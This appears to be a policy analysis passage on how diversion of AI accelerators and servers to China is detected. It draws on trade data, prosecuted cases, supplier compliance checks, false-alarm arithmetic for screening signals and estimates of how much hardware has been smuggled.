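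The World Customs Organization's BACUDA project, which South Korea's customs service funds, has published customs algorithms as open-source software. The November issue of WCO News (2026) featured newer AI projects, including one for auditing past declarations in Saudi Arabia and one for classifying goods in Dubai. Software that suggests the right tariff code could help officers notice a false description, provided it can use the weight, value or an X-ray image as well as the exporter's words.

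### What trade figures reveal about AI hardware

Malaysia's GPU imports attracted attention well before the United States added it to the countries that need a licence. SemiMedia, citing Taiwanese customs data, reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. April's imports were more than five times the 2024 monthly average. TrendForce (2025) reported that the GPUs' final destination was unclear and that Malaysia's possible role in evading US controls deserved closer scrutiny.

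According to TrendForce, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia had already surged in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its restrictions on sales to China. The timing could point to smuggling, but demand from Chinese companies renting servers in Malaysia would produce a surge at the same time. Shilov, in *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, cites media reports that Chinese companies are the main customers of Malaysia's cloud data centres. If they couldn't get AI servers in China, they had reason to rent them in Malaysia, and at least some of the imported machines ended up in local data centres.

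A very large increase in imports can simply mean that a country has joined the AI supply chain. Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). That is almost four times the average half-year in 2025, but few people would take it as evidence of smuggling to China, because Mexican factories assemble servers for US customers.

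The diversion cases are also small relative to this trade. The 50 servers that allegedly passed through Indonesia were worth about $22 million, less than 1% of Malaysia's GPU imports in April 2025. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case that allegedly went to China in about three weeks would be easier to notice, because they equal almost a fifth of that month's imports. But if the logistics company described them falsely to customs, they could appear in the statistics as a rise in exports of something else.

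A more informative approach is to calculate how much hardware should still be in the country:

hardware that should be present = imports − recorded exports

Investigators could then compare the answer with what data centres have installed. At the H200's later price of $27,000, $6.45 billion would buy about 239,000 accelerators. Running them all would take roughly 167 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. The true number could be quite different, because prices vary and the customs category may include other products. Still, if Malaysian data centres had added only 50 megawatts, someone would need to explain where the remaining accelerators were. They could be in storage until new buildings open, or in China. Even a perfect match wouldn't show who was renting the accelerators.

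The November 2026 licence rule gives investigators a better benchmark for the five countries it covers. They can compare the numbers of licensed and exempt servers with Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia, after allowing for goods already in transit. If Taiwan records 1,000 AI servers and the licences and exemptions cover only 700, investigators can trace the consignments containing the other 300 by exporter name and waybill number.

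## How the known cases were found, and what that says about the checks

Prosecutors have brought at least eight criminal cases over diverted AI hardware: six in the United States, one in Taiwan and one in Singapore. They usually describe what the defendants allegedly did, but not what first made investigators suspicious. The table therefore lists the first alert separately from the earliest publicly known obstacle the buyers met.

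| Case | What first alerted investigators | Earliest known obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore (Aperia and others) | Anonymous tip | None public |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Not disclosed | Agents detained an export in Atlanta |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Not disclosed | The server supplier's questions |
| Super Micro | Not disclosed | Holds and audits by the supplier's compliance staff |
| Janford Realtor | Not disclosed | Law enforcement stopped two exports |
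| Taiwan (130 servers) | Not disclosed | Customs stopped 56 servers |
| ALX Solutions | Not disclosed | None public |
| Earthmade Computer | Not disclosed | None public |

Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the country's authorities had acted on an anonymous tip. Three months after the Atlanta detention, someone also told US agents about the New Jersey warehouse in the Gatekeeper case. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies chip smuggling, told The Wire China that this person had acted "out of the goodness of their heart". Grunewald supports a bill that would reward people who report export violations.

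No official account credits a bank report, a payment alert or any other financial check with starting one of these cases. None credits journalists either. Prosecutors cite payments, such as the wires from China to Janford and ALX, as evidence, but investigators could have obtained those records after identifying a suspect.

The detentions are also hard to interpret because the public record doesn't establish why officers in Atlanta chose the shipment. If they chose it because the export filing looked wrong, the case is evidence that customs screening works. But an informant may have told them which crates to stop, in which case it is evidence for the value of informants.

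### Two orders that never went through

The best public evidence that a supplier's questions can stop a diversion is the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The account below is based on the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*, and the allegations are unproven.

The three began working together around May 2023, using Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers meant for China. In a group chat called "GPU Partnership", Kelly passed on a request for more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied, "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago."

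In October 2023 English ordered the 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company and certified that they were not going to China. In January 2024 English paid the company more than $20 million, about 12% of the price. English asked the company to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about its upcoming compliance review.

The company replied that Zheng's business was based in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. In early February the maker of the accelerators tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale was never completed. English tried again in April, ordering 500 servers for a second Thai company and signing another end-user certificate. That order failed too, though the Justice Department doesn't explain why.

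The payment apparently reached the supplier without any trouble from a bank. The trouble came when the names on an email were compared with the name on an order form, a check that cost the supplier nothing. The chip maker's check was stronger because it didn't depend on the group being careless. The chip maker looked for the end user instead of relying on a certificate that English had signed.

Suppliers' questions have had mixed results elsewhere. Lenovo's compliance team asked who would use Hao Global's first 60 baseboards and got a false answer, and Lenovo delivered them. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors called an Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) notes that Aperia was one of Nvidia's first official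 cloud partners in South-East Asia. Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty.

Nvidia says its due diligence has led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). If so, some of the "not disclosed" cases in the table may have started with a supplier's report. But in November 2026, 15 national security and AI policy specialists urged the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026).

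### What the tally leaves out

The tally covers only buyers who were caught, so it omits any front company that bought servers last year, shipped them to China and closed undetected. The checks such a company passed may be the weakest ones, but nobody can learn that from court papers. Even the Gatekeeper investigation left questions unresolved. The Wire China reported that some of the pallets came from a vendor in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu.

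The tally of known cases also leaves out successful prevention. If a bank refuses to open an account for a front company and the company gives up, there is usually nothing to prosecute. A check that has been turning buyers away could therefore look useless in the tally.

The list of known cases is also out of date by the time anyone can compile it. Prosecutors charged Zheng, Kelly and English in March 2026, about two years after their second order. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most such investigations take years, so court cases may not show how well the checks of 2026 worked until late in the decade.

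Some investigations may never lead to a prosecution. The best-known example is that of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The US Commerce Department began examining it in 2024 after the department's own monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). No prosecuted case is publicly known to have started this way. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the department then stopped. The Justice Department now leads the investigation.

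Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, and the auditors found about 86,000, according to Grunewald. Nvidia later said it identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Insiders told CBS News (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026) that smuggling cases had "died inside Commerce" and that investigators there had turned to the FBI. The tally of known cases may therefore reflect which cases officials chose to pursue as much as which checks worked.

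#### Confidential bank reports

Because suspicious activity reports are confidential, investigators treat them only as leads. They then subpoena the account records, which prosecutors cite in court.

In the ALX case, prosecutors listed transfers from Hong Kong and China without explaining how they first learned of them, so their account doesn't show whether the case began with a bank report. After the arrest of Earthmade's owner, an FBI official thanked unnamed private-sector partners, according to the US Department of Justice. Those partners could have been a bank, a supplier or an airline.

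No case has been publicly credited to a bank report, but the true number could be anything from zero to seven. The lack of credited cases is therefore very weak evidence that banks contributed nothing, and no evidence that they contributed much.

### How many alarms would be false

A check can catch most diversions and still produce mostly false alarms, because honest purchases vastly outnumber diversions.

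Suppose that 1 in 1,000 payments for AI hardware is part of a diversion, and that a check flags 80% of those payments and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 payments, the check would flag 80 of the 100 that are part of a diversion and 4,995 of the 99,900 that are honest. An investigator would have 5,075 flagged payments to examine, and about 1 in 63 would be part of a diversion.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what each flag leads to. If an analyst needs two hours to review a flag, reviewing all 5,075 would occupy about six analysts for a year, which seems reasonable for finding 80 diversions. For comparison, the US administration requested 1,077 positions for the Bureau of Industry and Security for fiscal 2027, Gerut reported, though the Bureau also enforces controls on many products besides AI hardware. Opening 5,075 crates or closing thousands of honest companies' accounts would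 be harder to justify.

Investigators can reduce the false alarms by requiring more than one signal. Each signal that a payment triggers changes the odds that it is a diversion:

new odds = old odds × (share of diversions flagged ÷ share of honest payments flagged)

Here the ratio is 80% ÷ 5%, or 16. The odds start at 1 to 999, rise to 16 to 999 after one signal, and reach 256 to 999 after two. The table assumes that every signal has the same error rates and that the signals are independent, so that among diversions, and separately among honest payments, a payment that triggers one signal is no more likely to trigger another.

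| Signals required | Diversions flagged, out of 100 | Honest payments flagged, out of 99,900 | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 80 | 4,995 | 1 in 63 |
| Two | 64 | 250 | About 1 in 5 |
| Three | 51 | 12 | About 4 in 5 |

The three-signal rule is more accurate, but it misses almost half of the diversions. An agency could require one signal before an analyst reviews a payment and three before officers open a crate.

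#### Signals from the same papers

Suppose a bank checks the description on the invoice, a forwarder checks the waybill and a customs officer checks the declaration. If the seller wrote "adapter" on the invoice and whoever prepared the other two documents copied it, all three checks rely on the seller's description. A false description that gets past the bank will also get past the forwarder and the officer.

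The same thing happens with honest mistakes. If a clerk types the wrong model number on an invoice, the error can spread to the waybill and the declaration and set off all three checks. In the extreme case, where the second and third checks always give the same result as the first, three flags are still right only 1 time in 63. An investigator who treated the checks as independent would believe the flags were right 4 times in 5.

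Most real signals are only partly independent. For example, a bank might flag customers with unfamiliar foreign payers, and an electricity company might flag data centres whose power use hasn't risen. An honest new cloud company could trigger both by collecting prepayments from abroad before its building is ready. If 40% of the honest payments that set off the first signal also set off the second, instead of 5%, the two together would wrongly flag 1,998 honest payments. If they still caught 64 diversions, 1 flag in 32 would be correct, compared with 1 in 5 if the signals were independent.

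The most useful combinations of checks draw on records that different parties make for different reasons, because someone who forges an invoice doesn't automatically change the bank's record of the payer, the airline's cargo weight or the manufacturer's list of serial numbers. In the Taiwanese case, by contrast, Flying Tiger supplied both the end-user statement and the price quotation that it passed off as a lease.

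The accuracy of a flag depends just as much on the share of payments that are diversions. If that share were 3% instead of 0.1%, a single flag would be correct about one time in three. The true share for hardware payments as a whole is unknown, but it is probably much higher for new resellers with foreign backers than for established cloud companies. Applying the same check mainly to those resellers would make it more accurate.

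### How much hardware the known cases cover

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares the cases by converting their hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do as many 8-bit calculations per second. A B200, a newer Nvidia accelerator, counts as about two and a half H100s. The last column compares each case with a cluster of 100,000 H100s working on one job.

| Case | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Share of a 100,000-H100 cluster |
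| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | 141% |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | 10% |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | About 5,600 | 6% |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | 1.8% |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | 1.6% |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | 0.1% |

Super Micro accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total of about 160,000 H100-equivalents, but its figure is based on the unproven assumption that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China. Counting only the $510 million that prosecutors specifically allege went there in spring 2025 would reduce the Super Micro figure to about 29,000. The table also leaves out the Earthmade and Taiwanese cases, which became public after Epoch AI's April study.

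Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of diversions has been discovered. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible and takes 25% as its middle value, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

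The total depends heavily on that guess. If the 160,000 H100-equivalents in the table were 80% of all diversions, the total would be 200,000. At 25% it would be 640,000, and at 10% it would be 1.6 million. Epoch AI's more elaborate method discounts allegations that may be false, includes the accelerators that Nvidia couldn't at first find at Megaspeed, and averages the result with a separate estimate based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much each sells.

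The think tank CNAS (2025) had already looked at the selling side, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI, CNAS estimated that 140,000 accelerators were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

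#### Evidence from trade statistics

China's import records may be more accurate than the exporters' paperwork. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted accelerators isn't illegal within China, so an importer there has less reason to declare them as adapters. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference is worth 8,000 servers at $400,000 each. Differences in how the two countries keep records could explain part of it.

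*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be 1.2 million accelerators if they were all H200s, at about 1.25 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, or about 860,000 if they were all B300s, which use more power. The estimate rests partly on private data, and it runs almost a year later than Epoch AI's, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

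Nanos and colleagues report that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. They acknowledge that China records imports by country of origin, so legal trade through hubs would also produce a large gap. Their figures for the average value of servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade are more persuasive, because $350,000 to $450,000 each is far too much for ordinary servers. Some of the hardware entering China in 2026 was licensed, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had arrived that way, worth about $1.1 billion at $27,000 each.

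### Could smuggled hardware train a leading AI model?

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building a serious data centre from smuggled parts was a "nonstarter", both technically and economically. The company says that data centres are large, complex systems and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products.

Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, partly agrees. He told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper are unlikely to produce the clusters of 100,000 to one million accelerators that the most advanced models require. All 7,000 or so accelerators that Hsu agreed to buy would have made up at most 7% of a 100,000-accelerator cluster.

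Epoch AI's middle estimate of the total is comparable to all the accelerators that the US company xAI had at the end of 2025. But those in the estimate went to many buyers, and one dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300. A thousand companies with 660 accelerators each can't easily train one very large model together, because the machines in a training cluster have to exchange data constantly.

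The Super Micro case is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's argument. The defendants allegedly diverted complete servers, which need much less assembly than loose accelerators, and there were enough to fill a large cluster if one buyer had received them all. Grunewald calculates that OBON, the Thai company that reportedly bought them, would have needed more than 100 megawatts to run them, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity.

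Chinese AI companies may already be using restricted hardware in China. The Wire China cites a Reuters report in which a senior US official said that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Chinese financing filings indicate that another developer, Moonshot AI, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, according to Grunewald. Moonshot AI disputes the filings. If the filings are accurate, documents written for lenders show that two companies with no obvious use for AI servers owned them.

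The computing power needed for a leading cluster also keeps rising. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the accelerators it makes with Google, according to Epoch AI. That is three times the middle estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If smuggling continued at its 2025 pace, a Chinese developer would therefore fall further behind each year, though the smuggled chips could still matter a great deal to a company with few other sources.

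Heim warns that smaller quantities may go to research institutions or military users, which generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes that the Chinese military needs its products, saying China makes enough chips of its own for military use. If Heim is right, a buyer might want only 2,000 accelerators. That is 250 servers, or about $75 million at $300,000 per server. A purchase of that size would be too small to notice in monthly trade figures and could be placed as a single order.
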